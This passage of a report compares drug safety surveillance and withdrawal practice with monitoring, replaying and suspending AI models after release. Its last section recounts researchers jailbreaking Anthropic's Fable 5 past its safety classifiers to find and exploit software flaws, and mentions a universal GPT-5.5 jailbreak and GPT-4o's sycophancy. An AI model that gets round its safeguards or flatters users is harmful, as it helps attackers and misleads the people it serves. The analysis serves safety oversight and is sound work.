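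| End of day | Failures expected so far | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 33 |

If the new version fails three times as often as the old one, the test almost always detects it, after 2.5 days on average. It detects a doubled rate 94% of the time, after 6.6 days on average, and a 50% increase about half the time. A test that could raise an alarm after one failure, instead of requiring three, would need a higher critical value, 3.63, and would detect a doubled rate slightly later and slightly less often.

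Releasing to a small share of traffic protects users by limiting the failures that occur during delays. If reviewers need a day to confirm each failure, a tripled rate would produce 300 more failures during that day at full traffic, compared with three in the staged rollout. Without such delays, the same test would detect a tripled rate at full traffic after roughly the same number of failures, in about 36 minutes, because failures would accumulate 100 times as fast.

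However, very rare harms take a long time to detect. If the old version fails once in 10 million conversations, at that rate the 1% rollout will produce only one failure every 100 days on average, and detecting even a tripled rate will take around eight months. By then the developer will probably have replaced the new version.

### Getting the expected number right

MaxSPRT assumes that the analyst knows *μ*, and early vaccine monitors got a misleading result when that assumption failed. When they tried sequential testing on older vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, a vaccine made from whole bacterial cells appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been rising over time, probably because data collection had improved.

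The first people to receive a product can also differ from those who receive it later. The shingles vaccine Shingrix at first appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, fivefold, but the apparent increase didn't last. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the vaccine maker Pfizer, mentions this case and reports that 14 of 18 recent monitoring studies used historical rates for comparison.

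A developer can avoid much of this trouble by choosing at random which users get the new version. Both groups then use the model on the same days and read the same news, so if the versions are equally safe, a group with 1% of the users should have about 1% of the failures. Letting enthusiasts opt in first would lose this advantage. The developer should also count affected users as well as failures, because otherwise one person who has the same bad conversation 20 times can trigger an alarm.

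Sequential tests assume that counts from earlier checks stay fixed, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. If a developer's reviewers reclassify old conversations or receive complaints weeks late, the alarm limits no longer guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

Statisticians have begun to adapt sequential tests to model updates. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a test for whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a set tolerance. Another model grades all the answers cheaply, and its grades help to choose which ones people should check. The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim under test at each human label. If the claim is true, the gambler can't profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. An analyst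 can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as the gambler has $20, without planning in advance how many times to look at the results.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes besides the model itself, including a different mix of users, new documents in a search system, altered tools and a revised refusal policy. Sequential tests also cover only the failures a developer has chosen to count, so they would not have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update unless OpenAI had been measuring it.

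### Sequential tests on incoming reports

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) applied sequential tests to reports from the public, comparing each group's share of reports with its share of all users. In American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by March 23, 2021. They used a stricter threshold because they were testing 29 groups at once. The result is promising, but it makes the test look better than it would in real use, because the researchers knew from later studies that myocarditis was the reaction to look for.

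Their method also shows how much an analyst has to assume about reporting. If a group's share of reports is *β* times its share of users, and each of its harms produces at most *b* times as many reports as the average harm, then its true risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. Suppose the new version in the first example carries 10% of the developer's traffic. It accounts for 30 of the 90 self-harm reports, so *β* is 3.3. If *b* is at most 1.5, the version is at least 2.2 times as risky as average. After the news story, though, *b* could easily be 3.3 too, and the reports would no longer be evidence of extra risk.

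This test requires traffic shares, which the developer of a hosted model knows. Nobody knows them for an open-weight model, so the only option is the cruder method of comparing reports with other reports.

### Did the model cause the harm?

When a statistical screen flags a drug, reviewers read the individual cases. If a patient developed jaundice after taking an antibiotic, they ask whether it began within a plausible time, whether a higher dose made it worse, and whether it cleared when she stopped. If the jaundice returned when she took the drug again, the evidence against the drug is much stronger, but doctors rarely test this on purpose because it could kill her. Reviewers also look for other explanations, such as hepatitis, alcohol or another medicine. A common questionnaire, the Naranjo scale, turns the answers into a score. Cutroneo and colleagues say that there is no gold standard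 for these reviews and that the written account of the case is essential. Outside researchers often lack it because the FDA leaves these accounts out of its public data to protect patients' privacy.

A developer that has kept the conversation can also run it again on both versions.

| Evidence | What replaying conversations can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Whether the new version gives a harmful answer where the old one does not | Whether the user was already in crisis |
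| Dose | Whether answers get worse as a conversation grows longer | Whether months of daily use harm someone |
| Stopping | Whether the harmful answers vanish on the old version | Whether the user recovers after quitting |
| Restarting | Whether they return on the new version, as many times as the developer likes | Whether the user would relapse |
| Other explanations | Whether the user's saved instructions, or a web page the model read, caused the answer | Illness, family troubles and other apps |

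Replaying a conversation once proves little, because a model's output is partly random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A difference between versions has to exceed that background rate. If the harmful answer appears in 12 of 100 reruns on the new version and 3 of 100 on the old one, the developer has reasonable evidence of a real change in that conversation.

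Replaying a random sample of conversations on the subject from both versions is fairer than replaying only the complaints, which would favor the old version because the new one had already failed in those conversations. The test is also fairer if the graders don't know which version wrote each answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates part of this process. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two versions. A blinded test on fresh pairs then checks the proposal, with a correction for the number of proposals tested. This method could find a side effect that nobody had thought to look for.

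Agents are harder to replay because the software and websites they used may have changed since. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests feeding the new model the tool results recorded during the original run, so that only the model's reasoning changes. This works until the new model requests something the old one didn't. Long chats raise a similar problem because a user who received a different second answer would probably have written a different third message.

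Replay also misses anything that was not recorded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that past logs omit work that never entered the system, and that a new model can change what people ask it to do. It therefore calls for trials on live work before a wider rollout. The gaps can be large. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave, but it had to leave out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything sent through OpenAI's programming interface, where many of the riskier uses may be.

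Replay is least useful for slow psychological harm, because someone who grows dependent on a chatbot over six months may never receive an answer that a grader would call harmful. Fast statistical monitoring doesn't help much either. Gandhi and colleagues consider it best suited to harms that appear soon after exposure, within a known period, and they found no study that had used it on medicines other than vaccines. A developer could instead keep a random group of users on the old version for months and survey both groups about their sleep, mood and friendships. The developer would need users' consent, and at the present pace of releases, both versions would often be obsolete before the results were ready.

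Misuse that continues offline is just as hard to trace. A developer can replay a conversation to check whether its model explains how to make a poison and whether the previous version refused. But it can't find out whether the user made the poison or would have found the recipe elsewhere.

### How often drug signals turn out to be real

Estimates of the share of signals that are confirmed range from one in ten to about four in five, largely because researchers count different things as signals and as confirmation. The highest figure comes from *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), which followed 603 potential signals that the FDA found in its adverse-event reports and published between 2008 and 2019. Of the 413 resolved by the end of 2021, 78% led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. But the FDA's staff had already screened these signals,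 and a label change doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. The researchers looked for independent studies of signals from 2014 and 2015, and found relevant ones for 57 resolved signals. These studies supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases. The agency may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on less than conclusive grounds because adding a warning has little downside.

Signals from academic data mining have a worse record. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) traced 56 suspected reactions that researchers had announced as new and found no study that confirmed any of them. Most had not been refuted either, because nobody had followed them up. Free databases and online calculators let a researcher test hundreds of drug-reaction pairs in an afternoon and publish the striking ones. Similarly, a developer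 that screens each new version of a model for 200 kinds of harm at the 5% significance level, without correcting for the number of tests, should expect about ten false alarms per version.

The vaccine monitors investigated all their signals, so their record is the most informative. In three years they tracked five vaccines, each for five to seven kinds of harm, among 9.2 million people a year. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, report ten signals. One was real and changed national policy: seizures in small children after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine. The other nine were spurious. With 25 to 35 tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of them. Yih and colleagues mainly blame wrong background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, and changes or errors in how doctors coded diagnoses.

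A low success rate is tolerable if checking takes little effort and the test catches most of the real dangers. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of past insurance records. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm about two harmless ones, but seven drugs are too few for a precise estimate. Later evidence supports signals much more often when they are strong enough to end a drug's sale. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, found later studies of 57 such drugs, which supported the link to deaths for 52 of them.

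For AI, the most direct test so far comes from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the press-based AI Incident Database. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The team also used each source to classify every month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion" of the harm. The two classifications matched 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

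The database's coverage explains part of the mismatch, since it extends beyond California and leaves out most minor collisions. It is still a poor result for a technology with few operators and heavy press coverage. Deepfakes have no official count, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the main open-source tools on GitHub. They dated the start of a lasting rise to March 2022, a year before the raw number of incidents surged. But bookmarks reflect programmers' interest more than the number of fakes people make, and there is no mandatory record to check the date against.

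## When drugs are withdrawn, and on what evidence

Regulators seldom take a drug off the market, even when they conclude that it probably causes harm. Of the 528 new drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, only 22 (4.2%) later left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs*. Even among drugs that had prompted an official safety alert, only about 5% to 7% were withdrawn, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*. About a third of the alerts in that study led to limits on how doctors could use the drug, and even more led to changes in its official product information.

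### Measures short of withdrawal

| Measure | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | The product information lists a new reaction, a warning, or patients who should not take the drug | Rofecoxib, a painkiller: heart attack and stroke, 2002 |
| Boxed warning | The US label carries the FDA's strongest warning, in a black frame | Antidepressants: suicidal thoughts in young people, 2005 |
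| Restricted use | The approval covers fewer patients or conditions | Alosetron, for irritable bowel syndrome: women only, 2002 |
| Restricted distribution | Doctors, pharmacies or patients must meet conditions before each supply | Clozapine, for schizophrenia: regular blood tests |
| Suspension | Sales stop during an investigation and may resume | Sertindole, also for schizophrenia, which later returned |

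A regulator can combine these measures, or skip the mild ones if the danger is urgent. Jeffrey Aronson, an Oxford pharmacologist, helped devise a set of questions for choosing among them: can doctors tell which patients are at risk, can they spot the reaction early or prevent it, and does the drug still do more good than harm for its intended patients? Clozapine can destroy a patient's white blood cells and lead to fatal infections, but blood tests usually reveal the fall in time, so doctors can keep using it. Regulators can't rely on such monitoring if a drug causes liver failure without warning in patients nobody can identify beforehand.

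The developer of a hosted model has rough equivalents of all these measures, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than change the documentation.

### What warnings achieve

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK*, reviewed 40 studies of 25 British safety communications. Where the data allowed, they compared prescribing after 12 months with the level expected from the earlier trend. Prescribing fell by 78% after withdrawals, 34% after restrictions on use, and 11% after messages that only told doctors to be aware of a risk. The figure for withdrawals is below 100% partly because Britain phased out the painkiller co-proxamol over two years. Prescribing fell by 47% after letters sent directly to doctors and by 13% after items in a drug bulletin. Regulators may save letters for graver risks, but the gap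 remained when the team looked only at restrictions on use.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the average warning, because researchers tend to study prominent cases and publish striking results. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, chose advisories from regulators' records in four countries. They left out any that coincided with other measures and compared most of the rest with a country that had issued no such warning. After 20 advisories that did not concern dosage, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% interval 0.7% to 10.9%). Advisories with explicit advice on prescribing did not have a detectably larger effect.

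Some warnings also have little lasting effect. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* found that a first alert about this powerful opioid had a limited effect in Tenerife over the following year. Use fell substantially only when the authorities introduced stricter measures.

Patients who stop one drug often start another, so a fall in prescribing doesn't necessarily improve health. Weatherburn and colleagues found that prescriptions for substitutes rose by 28%. The outcomes that regulators wanted to reduce, such as poisonings, fell by 10%, while unintended harms rose by 7%. The last two estimates are based on only seven outcomes. *Unintended impact of pharmacovigilance regulatory interventions* found that only 23 of 96 publications on European measures had looked for unintended effects like these.

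The FDA warned about antidepressants to make doctors watch young patients more closely for suicidal thoughts. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed 11 studies that met its standards for avoiding bias. The only study that measured this monitoring found no evidence that it increased. Several others found that young people received less mental health care, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicide deaths then rose markedly. The timing does not prove that the warnings caused those deaths, because other influences on suicide may have changed in the same years. Still, a prominent warning about emotional dependence on a chatbot could similarly drive away people the chatbot was helping.

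### Case reports usually decide

The largest body of evidence on withdrawals comes from *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). The three Oxford researchers searched WHO lists, regulators' websites and reference books for prescription drugs that at least one country had withdrawn because of suspected adverse reactions. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and recorded the best evidence available before each drug's first withdrawal.

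Case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients, were the evidence for withdrawing 330 of the drugs (71%). Randomized trials supported 27 withdrawals and systematic reviews six. The evidence has improved over time. Regulators and companies relied on case reports for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s, and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains just 26 drugs.

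Even withdrawals that followed reported deaths were mostly based on case reports. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier review of 95 drugs withdrawn after such deaths, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) found that this was true of 79. They suggest that regulators often followed the precautionary principle, under which a serious threat can justify action before the cause is proved.

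Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed later studies, which mostly confirmed the suspected link, and also asked whether withdrawal had been the right response. They applied Aronson's questions to 83 drugs linked to deaths and judged 80 of the withdrawals justified. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Aronson's questions cover only whether a milder measure would have been enough, on the assumption that the drug caused the deaths. The team found no confirmatory study for 26 of the drugs (31%).

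Waiting for a confirmatory study would usually have delayed withdrawal by years. The first such study typically appeared three years after the drug was withdrawn, and only 12 drugs had one before withdrawal. By the time a drug was withdrawn, a median of nine deaths had already been reported.

All these reviews start with withdrawn drugs, so they can't show how many other drugs had equally alarming case reports, stayed on sale and turned out to be safe. A regulator that withdrew any drug after a few reported deaths might also score well on this measure, while depriving patients of many useful medicines.

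A single report can be stronger evidence against an AI model than against a drug, because the developer of a hosted model can often confirm the harmful answer within hours by replaying the conversation.

### Years between the first report and the withdrawal

For the 462 drugs, the median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter took 15 years or more. Withdrawals were quicker in the review of deaths, where 31 of 81 drugs launched after 1950 left at least one market within a year of the first reported death, 12 more did so in the second year, and the other 38 (47%) took longer. The average delay was 13 years for deaths from overdose and four years for deaths at normal doses.

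Newer drugs have left the market sooner after launch, but this is partly because the list of withdrawals studied ends in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could appear on the list only if some country withdrew it within eight years, while a drug launched in 1960 could appear even if its withdrawal took 50 years. Despite this bias toward shorter times for recent drugs, Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time from the first report of a reaction to withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960. They attribute most of the shorter time from launch to withdrawal to earlier reporting of reactions.

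They recommend that regulators consider suspending drugs temporarily while investigating them. The delay overstates how long regulators had good reason to act, since a first report looks important only in hindsight. Many suspected reactions are reported in a journal once and never confirmed. This argument is weaker for rofecoxib, where the early warning came from a large randomized trial.

### Rofecoxib

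Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck then compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage. However, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*. Each group had about 4,000 patients, so these rates amount to around 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen.

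The FDA received these results in June 2000. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, the results had two possible explanations: rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, or naproxen might prevent them, as aspirin does. The researchers who ran the trial favored the second explanation. For naproxen to account for the whole difference, it would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With so few heart attacks in the trial, chance could have inflated the difference, and a smaller protective effect might have explained the rest. But the naproxen explanation was a guess, and millions of people were taking rofecoxib.

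In February 2001, the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems with rofecoxib. Outside scientists urged the agency to request further safety trials, but it did not, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. This trial did have a placebo group. Patients on rofecoxib were twice as likely as those on placebo to suffer events caused by blood clots, according to *Cyclo-Oxygenase (COX) Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Risk*, and the extra risk emerged after 18 months of treatment. The researchers stopped the trial early, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the first trial evidence.

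Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, gave the best-known estimates to a Senate committee two months after the withdrawal.

| Estimate of extra cases | How it was calculated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US | Risks from a study of patients of the health provider Kaiser | Graham himself thought it far too low |
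| 88,000 to 139,000 in the US | Risks from VIGOR and APPROVe | Ordinary users may have taken lower doses, or for less time |
| 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide | 16 extra per 1,000 patients in APPROVe, times 80 million users | Treats everyone as if they had taken it as long as the trial patients |

The first two estimates come from *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). Graham added that 30% to 40% of the people in the second estimate had probably died, which implies 26,000 to 55,600 deaths. His superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the same hearing (Los Angeles Times, 2004). *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives the worldwide figure, which is almost certainly too high because many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks.

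Spontaneous reports would not have settled the matter, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Depression among chatbot users poses the same problem. A trial that compares two chatbots could also leave the same doubt as VIGOR about which of them is responsible for a difference in depression rates.

### Countries reach different decisions

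Only 43 of the 462 drugs (9%) were withdrawn from every market where they had been on sale, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Of the 95 drugs linked to deaths, at least 16 remained on sale somewhere after two or more countries had withdrawn them. The first recorded death linked to metamizole, a painkiller that can destroy white blood cells, was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

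Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Companies discontinued 88 of them, often for business reasons, and the FDA withdrew the other 78. Of the 166 drugs, 25 remain on the market in at least one EU country, including 15 that the FDA withdrew.

Some disagreement between countries is reasonable, because a country may lack an affordable alternative or its patients may be less prone to the reaction. Lack of money and weak regulators also matter. Onakpoya and colleagues found far fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than in Europe, but they didn't know which drugs each country had approved, so some African countries may have had fewer drugs to withdraw.

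Drugs tend to be withdrawn worldwide when their manufacturers decide to stop selling them. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified 40 drugs withdrawn worldwide. The manufacturer acted first in 27 cases and a regulator in seven. In 39 of the 40 cases, the worldwide withdrawal came within a year of the first withdrawal in any country. A manufacturer can stop supplying every country at once, while a regulator's order applies only in its own jurisdiction. The developer of a hosted model can also withdraw it everywhere, and can do so much faster than a drug manufacturer.

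### Makena and the limits of the FDA's powers

A manufacturer that objects to a withdrawal can keep its drug on sale for years. In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect sign of benefit, as long as the company confirms the benefit later. For Makena, the indirect sign was fewer premature births, and the real aim was healthier babies. In the original trial of 463 women, about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo.

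The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women and reported its results in 2019. It found that 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. What followed took four years:

- In October 2019, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- In October 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal, and the manufacturer requested a hearing.
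- In October 2022, the FDA held the hearing, and its advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
- In March 2023, Covis, which by then owned Makena, offered to withdraw it but wanted time to wind down sales.
- In April 2023, the FDA refused the delay and ended the approval immediately.

The company argued that most women in PROLONG lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the original trial. It said Makena might still work for high-risk American women, who had no other approved treatment. The FDA's drug center replied that neither trial identified a group of women whose babies clearly benefited. Without a proven benefit, even modest risks such as blood clots and depression were hard to justify. The argument about risk groups divided the advisers in 2019, but another trial would have taken years, during which women would have kept receiving weekly injections.

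American law lets the manufacturer contest a withdrawal before it happens. The FDA can end an approval immediately only if the health secretary finds an "imminent hazard" to the public, as the secretary did in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug. An ineffective drug with modest risks would be unlikely to qualify. The FDA has been able to order label changes and restricted distribution since 2007. It has no general power to order a recall of ordinary prescription drugs, though it can ask for one, warn the public, or go to court to have stock seized. Ending Makena's approval made further shipments illegal but did not retrieve the doses already in clinics.

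In December 2022, Congress replaced the full hearing on withdrawing an accelerated approval with a quicker process that includes a written appeal. The FDA can now also require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants such an approval, so a company has less to gain from delay.

### Withdrawing a drug by mistake

Wrong withdrawals are harder to count than late ones, because few people study a drug once it is off the market. Of the 83 drugs in the review of whether withdrawals were justified, four (5%) later returned to a country that had withdrawn them. A return doesn't necessarily mean that the withdrawal was wrong. Alosetron, for example, left the American market in 2000 because it could cut off blood flow to the bowel, and returned two years later only for women, whom doctors thought less susceptible. A permanent withdrawal doesn't prove that a drug was dangerous either, because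 its maker may have no commercial reason to fund the trials that could show it was safe.

The evidence can also remain in dispute after a drug returns to the market. Reports in safety databases had suggested that sertindole raised the risk of death tenfold. Studies paid for by its manufacturer found no increase, and the drug returned, although publicly funded research had found a higher risk of heart problems.

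Withdrawing doxylamine was a clearer mistake. Women took it for nausea in pregnancy, in a pill that also contained vitamin B6. Its American manufacturer stopped selling the pill in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Bindel and Seifert report that later research disproved the link, and the treatment returned in 2013. For 30 years, American women had no approved drug for nausea in pregnancy, while Canadian women could still get the same combination.

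A mistake of this kind does less harm with a hosted model, because the developer can restore access within minutes of deciding to. Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable 5 within three weeks of the US government's order in June 2026. But businesses that had built products on the model lost it without notice, and some users probably moved to models with weaker safeguards, much as patients switch to other drugs.

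## Setting a threshold for withdrawing a model

A developer or regulator usually has to decide whether to suspend a model before anyone knows if it is really causing harm. One simple rule compares the harm that a suspension is likely to prevent each day with what the suspension costs. Suspend the model if

*p* × *h* × *r* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the signal is real, *h* is the daily harm if it is, *r* is the share of the harmful use that suspension would stop, and *c* is the daily cost of suspending. Much of that cost falls on ordinary users, who lose a useful model.

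If the signal has a probability *p* = 0.2 of being real, the harm would be *h* = 50 a day in arbitrary units, and suspension would cause a loss of *c* = 5 a day, the decision depends on *r*, the share of the harm that suspension would stop. If people can get the harmful help only from this model, *r* = 1 and the expected benefit of suspension is 0.2 × 50 × 1 = 10 a day. That is twice the loss, so the developer should suspend the model even though the signal is probably false. If copies or equivalent models remain available and suspension would stop only a tenth of the harmful use, the expected benefit falls to 1 a day and the developer should leave the model running. More evidence would not change that decision, because even certainty that the signal is real would raise the benefit only to 5 a day, the same as the loss.

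Dividing both sides by *h* × *r* gives the lowest probability that justifies suspension, *c*/(*hr*). In the example with *r* = 1, this threshold is 10%, which is also the share of signals that proved real in the American vaccine monitoring described earlier. If the harm were ten times as large, a 1% chance would be enough. A developer that suspends models whenever *p* is 0.2 will be wrong four times out of five and still prevent more harm than it causes, although its customers may disagree.

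The developer can use the same rule to decide when to restore access. If an investigation lowers *p* from 0.2 to 0.05, the benefit of staying offline drops to 2.5 a day, below the cost of 5, and the model should return. The rule also applies to milder measures. If a new filter would stop 90% of the harmful use at a cost of 1 a day, its net benefit would be 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 10 − 5 = 5 for a full suspension. The filter is therefore better once it is ready, and suspension is better than doing nothing until then.

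Some of the harm from suspending a model comes on the first day, when businesses that depend on it have to rearrange their work. If that disruption amounts to 20 units of harm, and each day of suspension brings a net benefit of 5 units, the suspension has to last more than four days to be worth it. A developer that can check a signal in an hour by replaying conversations should therefore usually do so before suspending the model, unless the possible harm is enormous.

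The hardest step is putting deaths and lost working hours on one scale. Rare disasters also make *h* difficult to estimate from experience. A daily chance of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster causing 50,000 units of harm amounts to an average of 50 units a day, but there is a 97% chance that no disaster occurs in the first 30 days. A threshold based only on observed harm would not trigger withdrawal before such a disaster.

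### Writing the threshold down before release

Once a model is popular, the developer knows how much revenue a suspension would lose, while the harm is uncertain and falls mostly on other people. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and bad publicity, its benefit from suspension in the example shrinks from 10 to 1, and it keeps the model available. A fair threshold is easier to agree on before release, when nobody knows whether the model will cross it. Outsiders can then check whether the developer kept to the threshold, and staff who receive an alarming report can act without debating the standard.

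A usable threshold would specify the evidence required, the response, the deadline, the person in charge and the conditions for the model's return. For example, a developer might promise to suspend a model within four hours if two reviewers confirm that a jailbreak gives ordinary users expert help with a biological weapon that no other available model provides. Someone also needs the authority to act on unlisted dangers, because no list will cover every harm. OpenAI, for instance, would probably not have written a threshold for sycophancy in early 2025, when it wasn't testing for it.

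Developers have written much more about when to release a model than about when to withdraw one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting plans to release a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Withdrawing a model already in use is not among the nine elements that METR lists as shared by many of the frameworks, although individual frameworks may provide for it.

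| Developer | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability: the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability: the model creates a new kind of threat | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | The model crosses a capability threshold, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons | Stronger safeguards, set in advance for that threshold |
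| Meta | A critical risk that Meta can't mitigate | Development stops |
| Amazon | Tests show that the model has crossed a critical capability threshold | The development team applies appropriate safeguards |

These triggers all concern what a model can do or could help someone do, much of which developers can test before release. After release, a model may become dangerous because its safeguards fail, even if its abilities haven't changed. OpenAI's rule against releasing a High model without adequate safeguards suggests that OpenAI should reconsider the release if a jailbreak defeats those safeguards. But the commitment, as METR quotes it, applies to the decision to deploy and sets no threshold for withdrawing the model.

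Meeting even the highest threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and said it had significantly strengthened the protections. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards at this level but does not forbid release.

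### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No agreed standard existed for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline when the US government forced a decision in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplied the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers that block dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

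Within three days, US officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model. By its account, the government intervened when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

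The letter ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It relied on export-control powers and cited national security. Anthropic said that day that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The administration described the source of the jailbreak report only as a "highly credible trusted partner".

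Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only a specific behavior, should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. The record of other models supports this. CNAS notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was still on the market in June. Suspending every jailbroken model would leave few available, but that doesn't mean this particular jailbreak was harmless.

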